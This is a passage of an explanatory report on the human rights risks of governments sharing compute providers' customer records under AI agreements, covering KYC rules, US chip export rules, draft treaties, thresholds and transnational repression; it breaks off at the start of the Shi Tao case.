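# Human rights risks of sharing compute customer data between states

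## What is compute customer data, and how might states share it?

Compute customer data are the records that companies keep on the people and organizations that rent computing power from them. "Compute" here means computing power, mainly that of the specialized chips on which developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. These chips are expensive and scarce, so many developers rent them from a compute provider, which may be a global cloud company or a small firm with one hall of servers. The provider learns who its customers are, how they pay and roughly how much computing they do.

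Governments are interested in these records because training a powerful model takes so much compute that a provider will almost certainly notice it. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore require providers to identify their customers and report the large ones under common rules. The duty to identify customers comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer" (KYC). A bank must establish who a client is before opening an account and keep the evidence.

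The human rights problem arises if the member states of such an agreement share what providers report. A government that persecutes its critics could then learn which exiles, researchers and foreign firms rent chips abroad. It could also cite the agreement as international approval for watching compute users at home. No scheme for sharing these records between states appears to be in force, so the evidence on the risk comes from the proposals, national rules, and older systems through which states already exchange names, such as Interpol and the exchange of banking intelligence.

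### What a customer record contains

The most detailed official list of what a provider might have to record is in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. The Bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Its proposal covered American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. The middle column below lists what the Bureau wanted providers to hold on each foreign customer. The right-hand column is an inference about what a hostile reader could do with it.

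| Field | What the 2024 proposal asked for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full legal name; for a firm, every name under which it does business | The person, or the tie between a known organization and a discreet trading name |
| Address | Home or business street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service | Where someone lives and works |
| Legal seat | For a company, partnership or trust, the jurisdiction whose law governs it | Which government can put pressure on it |
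| Beneficial owners | Each individual with substantial control or a stake of at least 25 percent | The people behind a company set up to keep their names out of sight |
| Payment | Card or account number, transaction identifier, virtual currency wallet | The bank, the funder, and a thread to other purchases |
| Email and telephone | Contact details | Accounts on other services, and a target for phishing or spyware |
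| Network addresses | The internet address behind each log-in or administrative action, with date and time | Approximate location, travel and working hours |
| Proof of identity | A copy or description of any document the provider relied on, and notes on discrepancies | Possibly nationality, date of birth and passport details |

Some of these fields are more dangerous than others, and the customer's name may not be the most dangerous. Someone with reason to hide can keep their name off the account by renting through a friend's company, though the ownership field would still identify them if they control that company. The log of network addresses is harder to falsify month after month, and it reveals the customer's city and any move to another city unless they always connect through a relay.

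When the Bureau first asked for comments, in 2021, respondents said that providers collect no uniform set of data, though they normally require an email address and a means of payment. The Bureau believed that many providers already collected most of the data it wanted. Both statements can be true of different companies, and together they suggest that a KYC rule would require some providers to collect data they don't yet hold, as well as give governments access to existing files. The Bureau dropped one field, national identification numbers, because it thought that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to establish identity.

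The proposal would also have required providers to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Providers would have had to prevent third-party access, through encryption or similar means, and limit employee access to those with a need to know. But the ban on third-party access had an exception for access that is "otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful". That exception is wide enough to cover any demand a government can make lawful under its own statutes, and a treaty that authorized sharing would extend it to every member.

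### Identity, usage and content

A provider holds three layers of information about a customer, and much of the argument over sharing depends on which layer would be shared.

Identity data are the fields in the table. Usage totals are the amount of compute the customer used. Workload content covers what the customer did with that compute, including the code, the training data, the finished model, and the questions users typed into the model.

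Usage totals need some arithmetic. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the usual estimate for a training run is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip and a reference point in this field, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A thousand of them running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak perform about 10^24 operations. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing system and can estimate the rest, so it can work out the total without opening any of the customer's files.

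This is why advocates of reporting say it intrudes fairly little on privacy. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), argue that non-confidential information which providers largely have already can show how much compute a workload used and what type it was, such as large-scale training or the everyday running of a finished model. The argument holds for the content of a workload but is much weaker for the customer's identity, because a usage total is useful to a regulator only once it is linked to a name, and it is then also useful to anyone searching for that name. Between firms, the total is sensitive even without other data, since a competitor who learns that a laboratory has tripled its rented capacity learns something about its next product.

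### What governments already require

The 2024 proposal would have left most customer records with the providers. Each provider would have sent the Bureau an annual certification describing its identity checks, with figures such as its number of customers and the number of foreign accounts it had been unable to verify. Providers would have routinely reported names to the government in only one case, when a foreign person rented compute to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. They would have had to report at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. An American provider would also have had to make its foreign resellers collect the same information from their own customers, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings.

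None of this took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI-training reports in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. No final version seems to have followed. The United States has instead targeted compute customers through chip export controls.

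For years those controls did not cover rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could lawfully rent time on one in a third country. The Bureau did tighten the rules on the chips themselves, and since November 2023 an exporter has needed a license to ship them to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

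The interim final rule of November 2026 extends that test to renting. An interim final rule binds at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards; this one took effect on November 19, 2026, with comments open until January 19, 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's official term for AI.)

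The rule requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center, in any country, that provides a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance.

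A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. The operator must add up capacity across "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to work as one. Total processing performance measures capacity, whereas FLOP thresholds measure the operations performed in a whole training run, so converting between them requires an assumption about time. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take between five and six weeks to perform 10^24 operations.

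The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The Bureau's summary describes this as part of complying with the license requirement and does not list identity fields as the 2024 text did. The summary also mentions a separate reporting condition for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These exports now need a license, but shipments there to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter or other transferring party files reports.

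The November rule pushes operators toward building a KYC scheme like those used in banking, though it is not one itself. A data center in Malaysia with American chips cannot tell whether it has broken the rule unless it knows where its large customers are headquartered and who ultimately owns them. Not asking is a poor defense, since US export law treats willful avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which pick products or posts for users of shops and social networks, and an operator that relies on this exemption has to know something about the workload as well as the customer. Operators that already served companies covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a license to continue, and an application seems unlikely to succeed without naming the company served.

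Operators in third countries will hold the due-diligence files, which their local governments may be able to demand. The Bureau does not discuss this side effect in its summary. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which gives their governments their own reason to look at who rents what.

A less noticed US rule from January 2026 comes closer to data sharing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, subject to conditions. An exporter that wants case-by-case review instead of a presumed refusal must describe the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and give the US government a list of any intended remote users who are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in,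 China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The exporter must get these names from the buyer or another party to the deal. In practice, a Chinese cloud company that wants the chips must tell an American seller which of these users it plans to serve, and the seller passes the list to the US government. The requirement applies to users of any size.

The names of compute customers thus already reach a foreign government. Unlike in the schemes that worry human rights advocates, the names pass through a commercial chain rather than from another state. They also go from an authoritarian country to the United States, while exiles would be endangered by names going the other way. But names could flow in that direction too, because any state that controls something providers badly want could set the same condition.

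Some other countries already require providers to identify their customers by law. In April 2022, India's computer emergency response team ordered data centers, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private servers to keep customers' validated names, contact details, ownership, network addresses and reasons for hiring the service for five years after the customer leaves. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing network access and several other services, and to assist the police and state security agencies. Russia requires hosting companies to join a state register and to identify customers before serving them.

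Under these laws, the Chinese and Russian governments can already find out who rents servers from companies under their control, but they lack the records held by providers in places like Frankfurt or Toronto. The added danger of a sharing scheme lies mostly in those foreign-held records, and a fair assessment should not count surveillance that already happens without the scheme.

### What the proposals would add

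KYC for compute began as a national measure. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold of compute, adjust it as technology changes, and require providers to keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones. They expected this to give earlier warning of sudden advances in AI and to make export controls more precise, since a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time but a chip can't be recalled once sold. They also wanted the United States to seek international alignment, because customers would otherwise move to providers in countries without such a rule. This alignment means that many countries impose similar duties on providers, which doesn't require governments to share customer records with each other.

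The following year, Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes them as intermediaries between the state and AI developers, who would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by cutting off violators. The paper, too, treats international reach as key, and it calls balancing confidentiality against risk reduction a critical challenge. The larger role matters for human rights because providers that verify and enforce act on their customers as well as holding evidence about them. If a provider does this at the request of a foreign state, a critic of that state living elsewhere could lose access to computing without any decision by an official in their country of residence.

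*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty under which AI development above a compute threshold needs rigorous oversight, including audits, through an international network of AI safety institutes. Compute providers would carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks and report usage to a designated authority. The risk to an exile or a foreign firm depends almost entirely on what that authority is. A national regulator would hold the names of its own country's providers' customers, whereas an international body would hold the names of all providers' customers, and the risk would then depend on which members could see them.

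In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race toward superintelligent AI, published a stricter draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Although the draft is far more intrusive than a KYC treaty in other ways, notably in its monitoring of researchers, its registers would list chips and the sites that house them, not customers. A leaked copy would show where the hardware is but would not by itself show who rents it. Small sites offer less protection, because the address of a 20-chip cluster that a laboratory or a dissident media group runs for itself identifies the user.

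Two political initiatives from the autumn of 2026 do not appear to include sharing customer data. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as the subjects of a proposed "Manchester Compact" between nations. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) describes internal safety teams and outside auditors under the White House accord of September.

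### Four ways to arrange it

"International KYC for compute" can refer to arrangements with very different consequences for the customer. For example, an engineer who fled state A might live in state B and rent chips there for a project that documents abuses by A's police. Both states have joined an agreement on AI, and the provider in B has identified the engineer correctly.

Under common rules with no sharing, the agreement sets what providers must record, above what threshold and for how long, and no information about individuals leaves the country. State B may have to show that it enforces the rules. Something like the annual certifications in the 2024 US proposal, which contain counts and descriptions of procedures, would be enough. State A learns that B has a working system, but it learns nothing about the engineer unless it hacks the provider or bribes an employee. The drawback is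 that each state must trust what the others say about large customers, which rivals in AI are especially reluctant to do.

Request-based sharing leaves the files where they are but lets A ask for one, which B's authorities can provide or refuse. The engineer's safety then depends on whether B's officials recognize a political request labeled as a cybercrime or AI-safety inquiry, and on whether they have the time and legal power to refuse it. B also learns from each request whom A is looking for, and the requests leave a record of how often A asked and on what grounds.

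In a pooled registry, an international body keeps a central database of customer records on behalf of the member states. This would serve verification best, because the body could notice a developer that splits one training run among providers in five countries, with each part below the reporting threshold. It is also the most dangerous arrangement for the engineer. If members can search the database, A could look up the engineer without anyone in B ever seeing the query, and a single breach or corrupt official could expose the customers of every member state. Rules on access can reduce the first danger, but reducing the second by much would require keeping fewer names in the database.

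Under the remaining arrangement, other states receive only aggregate or yes/no answers. A might learn that providers in B sold a certain amount of compute last quarter, or that no unregistered customer exceeded the threshold. Cryptographic methods might let A check these answers without trusting B's word. Advocates of verification have reason to find this attractive, but restricting the form of the answers does not by itself protect individuals. The question "Did anyone exceed the threshold?" is harmless to the engineer, but "Is this person a customer of yours?" also takes a yes or no, and a yes would tell A's police all they wanted to know. Totals can also expose individuals. If B has only one customer above the threshold, the national total for large customers is that customer's usage. Such a system protects people only if the agreement fixes in advance which questions a state may ask and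 the minimum number of customers that any released total must cover.

Real schemes could combine these arrangements. An international body might hold an index of customers while national authorities keep the full records. A search would then return only a match, and a state that wanted more would have to send a request. For most customers, this would be better than a pooled registry. It would help the engineer less, because the match alone would tell state A which country to search.

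## Whose records would be reported?

Sharing can only expose people whose records enter the system, however the member states arrange it. Whose records enter depends first on the reporting threshold, the amount of compute above which a provider must report a customer or a training run. Governments and researchers have proposed thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000, and some identification rules have no threshold.

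### What a threshold means in chips and money

AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the trade measures their use in GPU-hours, meaning one chip for one hour. A training run needs

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

where utilization is the share of peak speed achieved and 3,600 converts hours to seconds.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has some of the lowest thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require anyone planning a run above 10^22 to seek approval and accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers (FP8) and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations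 per second, so on these assumptions it performs about 3.56 × 10^18 in an hour. A run of 10^22 FLOP would then take about 2,800 GPU-hours, or 7.3 days on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

The B300, a newer Nvidia chip, is a better guide to current prices. It rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Its peak speed is about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, so at the same utilization 10^22 FLOP takes one B300 about 1,235 hours and costs roughly $8,900. The other rows follow by multiplication.

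| Training run | H100-hours | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 758 H100s | Rental cost on B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,800 | 7.3 days | 4 hours | $8,900 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 281,000 | 2 years | 15 days | $890,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 20 years | 5 months | $8.9 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 200 years | 4 years | $89 million |

The threshold in the US export rule of November 2026 is equivalent to 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824). With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, all the durations in the table would be two and a half times as long. The costs cover only the final run, not the experiments before it.

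*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) states that renting enough compute for 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million. But its inputs are for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training run used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth as much. For 10^26 FLOP, the same inputs give about $520 million. Most of the gap between that figure and $89 million comes from the paper's more cautious assumptions about number format and utilization, and the rest from cheaper computing. The corrected figure still supports the paper's conclusion that only large companies operate at this level.

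At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the list of names would be longer but still consist of organizations. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained above that level by mid-2025, and the number has surely grown since. At 10^22 FLOP, the list could also include individuals and small organizations, because a graduate student with a grant, a well-paid hobbyist or a small newsroom can afford $8,900 of compute.

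A rule that covered every account would include much smaller customers. For around $5 a month, someone can rent a small virtual server (a slice of a shared machine) to host a website or set up a connection that gets around censorship. Such a server usually has no AI chip. If its single processor core ran constantly at 10^11 operations per second, it would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a threshold set in FLOP would never cover the person renting it. The identity checks in the 2024 US proposal would have covered such renters if they were foreign, since the checks applied to foreign customers of any size. India's order on virtual private servers already covers them. An AI treaty that borrowed its identity rules from general cloud regulation would therefore be far more dangerous to dissidents than one that started at 10^24 FLOP, even if diplomats called both "KYC for compute".

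### Dissidents and exile media

Exiled critics mostly need small amounts of ordinary computing: a server for the website and another for its copy, storage for leaked documents or video evidence, and relays that carry readers' traffic past a censor. In 2018 Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, released Outline, a tool that lets a newsroom set up its own relay on a rented cloud server.

Some of these groups also have a use for AI chips, which speed up transcription, translation and searches through large archives, but this work takes very little computing. By a standard approximation, training a language model takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of words the model learns from. A group that adapts a freely available model with 7 billion parameters to a minority language, using 100 million tokens of text,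 needs about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 can do this in little more than an hour, and the group could repeat it more than 2,000 times before reaching 10^22 FLOP.

A dissident's record is of almost no use for overseeing AI, but it can be very useful to the police of the state the dissident fled. Suppose an exile newspaper rents a server in state B as a relay for its readers and sources in state A. Internet companies in A can log which addresses their users connect to, but the relay's address is one among millions. If A's police obtain the B provider's customer record, they learn that the newspaper rents that address and can search the logs for everyone who has connected to it. Even if the police can't reach the editor in B, they can reach the readers and sources in A, who never rented anything.

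It is an open question how many customers need this kind of anonymity, and for what. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) discussed decentralized compute markets, where people can rent chips outside the big cloud companies. Before regulators limit anonymous use of these markets, Kembery wrote, they should find out who the users are, what they use the markets for, and whether they value anonymity or come for low prices and short contracts. Regulators should also find out which details users would give up, and how good their reasons are for keeping the others private. Kembery expects some of these reasons to be weak, such as fear of spying by the US National Security Agency, but accepts that others may be "hugely important".

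Exiles are among the customers with a good reason to withhold details. Which details they withhold matters most here, because Kembery notes that some customers might give their name but not their purpose, and others the reverse. An exile newspaper can often describe its purpose harmlessly, as web hosting, but it needs to keep its name out of the file, and the name is the first thing a KYC scheme collects.

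### Researchers

University researchers work much closer to the thresholds. Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024. A single project using the whole cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in under ten hours and 10^24 in about 39 days. In practice many groups share such a cluster, but one group could still reach 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens.

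Under a plain KYC rule, a report on a run like this might name the university and perhaps the professor in charge. The MIRI draft goes much further. In an example from Scher and colleagues, three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would be enough to bring a site under monitoring. The government would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to the agreement's technical body before it starts, along with all the training code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse.

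Training data can include medical records, private messages or interviews with people who would be in danger if identified. The draft has sensible safeguards against copying this data. The technical body's staff would look at it under supervision, a log would record their access, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. But another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. That would include any notes its staff made about a dataset. A linguist building a large training set would therefore have reason to leave out the testimony of Uyghur exiles.

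The draft's provisions on researchers don't depend on compute. To check that nobody is doing banned research, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent fields. They also suggest monitoring where these people work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Reports on the monitoring results would go to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential.

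Chinese officials could ask to interview a Chinese AI scientist who has emigrated to Canada and criticizes Beijing, and could learn who employs the scientist, however little computing the scientist uses. For the scientist, this is worse than any customer registry. The draft allows the researcher's "home state" to oversee interviews and prevent misconduct. This protects the scientist if "home state" means the country of residence, but if it means the country of nationality, China would oversee the interview.

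Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including the tracking of researchers. They answer that the current race toward superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency to limit abuse. One can accept the comparison with the race and still object to the unfiltered transfers. They justify these transfers by arguing that the two powers distrust each other and want to verify independently. That argument is persuasive for chips and training runs, but less so for the employment of individuals in third countries. Still, a group of researchers who all left their public jobs at once could be an early sign of a secret project.

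### Foreign firms

Nearly all the customers above 10^25 FLOP are companies, so a high threshold does not keep their records out of the reports. It remains an open question what a rival, or a rival's government, would learn from their usage totals.

A rough idea of the coming model's size, to begin with. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that a fixed training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting that ratio into the earlier approximation gives

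training FLOP ≈ 120 × parameters²

so a run of 10^25 FLOP suggests a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens. Many developers depart from this ratio, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The timing is harder to disguise. A firm that rents thousands of closely linked chips for four months and then gives them up has probably finished training, and a competitor can start preparing for the launch.

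Sastry and colleagues warn about this kind of leak. Leading AI companies increasingly keep their training compute secret, sometimes even from most of their own staff, and the figure would help competitors and rival states judge how much they must invest to match a model. Cloud companies are similarly discreet about the location, capacity and operation of their data centers. Each official with access to such information gives attackers another way to get it. Leaks would hurt the firms, and could also damage trust between developers and speed up the race that the oversight was meant to slow.

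The chip trade already shows how much customer information a powerful enough party can obtain. Faisal relays a report in the technology publication The Information that Nvidia now requires "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power, to name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before it decides which companies get chips. Nvidia would not comment on the report and has not made the requirement public. If the report is right, a single company is assembling something like a pooled registry for part of the market, with no treaty and no public rules on who may see it. Capacity needs are also more revealing than past usage because they concern the future. Some large renters of Nvidia's chips are designing their own, and they may not want to tell Nvidia how much computing they will need next year.

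Nvidia's list weakens the argument that customer identities and capacity are too sensitive for any outsider to collect, but it doesn't prove that firms would accept the same demand from governments. Neoclouds comply because they can't do business without the chips, and a treaty organization would lack that leverage unless its members controlled the chip supply.

A leak could reveal a firm's total training compute, which would harm it commercially, or get someone's relative jailed, which is a different kind of harm. In negotiations, large firms have the lawyers and political influence to resist careless sharing, and their resistance would also benefit dissidents. But the firms might settle for rules that protect trade secrets without protecting the individuals named in the same files.

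### Do high thresholds protect individuals?

Sastry and colleagues argue that identity checks would place almost no privacy burden on consumers if they applied only to direct buyers of very large amounts of computing. Almost everything people do now involves computing, they note, so monitoring it can reveal private matters, and central stores of such records would attract bad actors. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing and non-AI chips out of any scheme.

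The numbers above suggest they would be right when such a rule first took effect. A registry with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would contain AI companies and very few others, and any exile newspaper would use far too little compute to be included. The doubts are about whether the threshold would later change and how providers would treat customers below it.

Thresholds may have to fall because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in a little over four years to keep covering models of the same ability. Kembery cites the same research as finding that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months, so the hundredfold drop would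 take about three to seven years. Kembery also extrapolates from a forecast of falling training costs that someone could train a small model like Microsoft's Phi-3 for about $83 in 2029. A rule that still aimed to cover such models would apply to practically anyone who rents a chip.

Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would in any case be morally undesirable. This is one of their main reasons for banning research into more efficient training, so their draft in effect monitors researchers instead of small customers.

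Whether thresholds must fall depends on the agreement's purpose. Sastry and colleagues point out that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time, while the most advanced models keep needing more. An agreement meant to track the leading developers could raise its threshold as they use more compute, but one meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability would have to lower it. The first kind is much safer for individuals. Even a fixed threshold would gradually cover more firms as their compute use grows, so Sastry and colleagues want regulators to consider at least once a year whether to raise or lower thresholds.

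Frequent review carries its own risk if thresholds are easy to lower. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would endanger security. The change would need the executive council's approval only after that period. Other governments would still know about the customers whom providers reported during those 30 days, even if the threshold went back up.

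A developer can avoid a report by dividing a training run among several accounts, so any serious rule has to add up accounts that belong together. To find them, a provider must compare owners, payment cards and network addresses, including those of accounts too small to report. How small an account it must examine depends on the threshold. Suppose it examines every account that uses at least 1 percent of the reportable amount. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that means accounts using 10^24 FLOP or more, which costs about $890,000 to rent. With a threshold of 10^22, it means accounts using 10^20 or more, which costs about $90. The 1 percent is arbitrary, but some such cutoff seems workable with the higher threshold, because dividing a run of 10^26 FLOP into $90 pieces would take a million accounts, and the chips in a large training run need fast connections with each other. With the lower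 threshold, preventing evasion means checking nearly everyone who rents an AI chip. If developers also split runs between countries, some international body would have to see the small accounts as well.

Some dissidents will be in the registry anyway because of where they work. A report on a large customer may name its owners and the people who manage its account. If an engineer who fled state A founded an AI company in state B and kept 30 percent of the shares, the ownership field in the 2024 US proposal would have covered that engineer. If an exile runs a large laboratory's computing cluster, the log-in records would show where and when that person works. Few people are in this position, but they are easy to identify, and some have relatives still in A. Naming only the organization in reports would avoid most of the problem, but a regulator may particularly want to know about a secretive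 owner.

Over-compliance is the hardest problem to solve, and the clearest evidence of it comes from recent events in the chip trade. The US rule of November 2026 allows business with Chinese firms below its threshold, but sellers have been much stricter. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that early that month, before the rule appeared, Nvidia was telling data-center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Ten days after the government announced the rule, sellers of Nvidia chips had told some neoclouds that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

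The sellers are cautious because losing one small Chinese customer costs a provider little, while losing its supply of chips could ruin it. But a provider can't promise that it has no Chinese customers unless it knows where every customer is headquartered, even one that rents a single chip for a weekend. A threshold of several hundred chips has thus given these providers a reason to check every customer.

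Nvidia's vetting in Asia suggests how thorough customer checks can be. Nvidia cut its list of authorized customers there by more than half, and reportedly sent staff to data centers, verified contracts and interviewed end users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. The checks were meant to stop smuggling, and nobody appears to have been looking for dissidents. But checks like these could also reach a Chinese exile who runs a small translation company in Kuala Lumpur. The US rule doesn't cover the company, because its headquarters are in Malaysia, but a nervous provider may still ask for the owner's passport, and then either turn the company away or keep a copy of the passport.

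A provider that keeps the passport copy need not report it, since the customer is far below the threshold. But if the threshold limits only what providers must report, and member states can request any record a provider holds, the Chinese police can still ask for the copy by giving the exile's name.

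## How have governments misused names obtained from others?

The copy of a passport in a provider's files harms someone only when a government connects it to something it wants to punish. A customer record can help the police identify who carried out an act, such as publishing a leaked document, or find a person whose name they already have.

What the government does next depends largely on whether it can reach the person. Someone at home can face charges. If the person lives abroad, the government may persuade the host country to detain or deport them, or it may target whatever they left behind. In December 2024 Hong Kong's police offered HK$1 million for help catching Carmen Lau, who worked for the Hong Kong Democracy Council, an advocacy group in Washington. The authorities needed only a name to act against Lau's colleague Anna Kwok. They declared her an absconder, cancelled her passport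 and made it a crime to handle her money, and in May 2025 they charged her father with trying to handle it. Neither woman lived in China, and a UN report published by ISHR, a Geneva nonprofit, describes both as alleged victims of reprisals for working with UN human rights bodies.

The most likely harm to a firm is theft. A state's hackers can use a record of which provider hosts a laboratory's models, and which employee administers the account, to choose a target and a person to deceive. No public case seems to have started from a shared customer register, so this part of the risk is inferred.

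### How often governments pursue critics abroad

Freedom House, an American nonprofit that monitors political freedom, counts incidents of transnational repression, in which governments pursue critics who live abroad. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's, have tried to silence people abroad, and China is responsible for the most incidents.

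Of the incidents in 2025, 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations. The host country's police or immigration officers usually carry these out, so the pursuing government probably had local help in about three quarters of the incidents. Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025, although other countries had offered to take them. Kenya's foreign minister admitted that Kenyan police had helped Ugandan agents seize Kizza Besigye, a Ugandan opposition leader, in Nairobi. States that hand people over in this way would probably also share records about them.

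Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan write that democracies rarely if ever help foreign security services directly, but that some deport dissidents through their immigration systems. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia promptly arrested both. An exile's data could reach their home government in a similar way if one ministry protects dissidents but another has different priorities.

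These figures leave out a great deal. Freedom House counts direct physical incidents such as killings, assaults, detentions and deportations, but not online intimidation. It said that an earlier year's figures probably represented only a small fraction of all cases. For the United States, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan excluded people who were still in immigration detention or whose fate after deportation they couldn't establish. Two barristers who write for Red Notice Monitor, a blog about Interpol, also point to unexplained visa refusals and bank accounts closed for "compliance", harms that the victim may never trace to a foreign request.

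The published totals also don't show how governments found their targets, except where Interpol was involved. The share of the 1,375 incidents that began with a record from a company or another state is therefore unknown, and evidence that governments used such records has to come from individual cases.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

One of the best-documented cases began in April 2004, when Shi Tao, a newspaper editor in the Chinese city of Changsha, took notes on a secret Communist Party directive at a staff meeting. The directive warned the media to keep to official policy before the fifteenth anniversary of the 1989 democracy protests. At 11:32 that night, Shi used a Yahoo account at the office to email his notes to the editor of a pro-democracy website in New York, and asked the editor not to name him.

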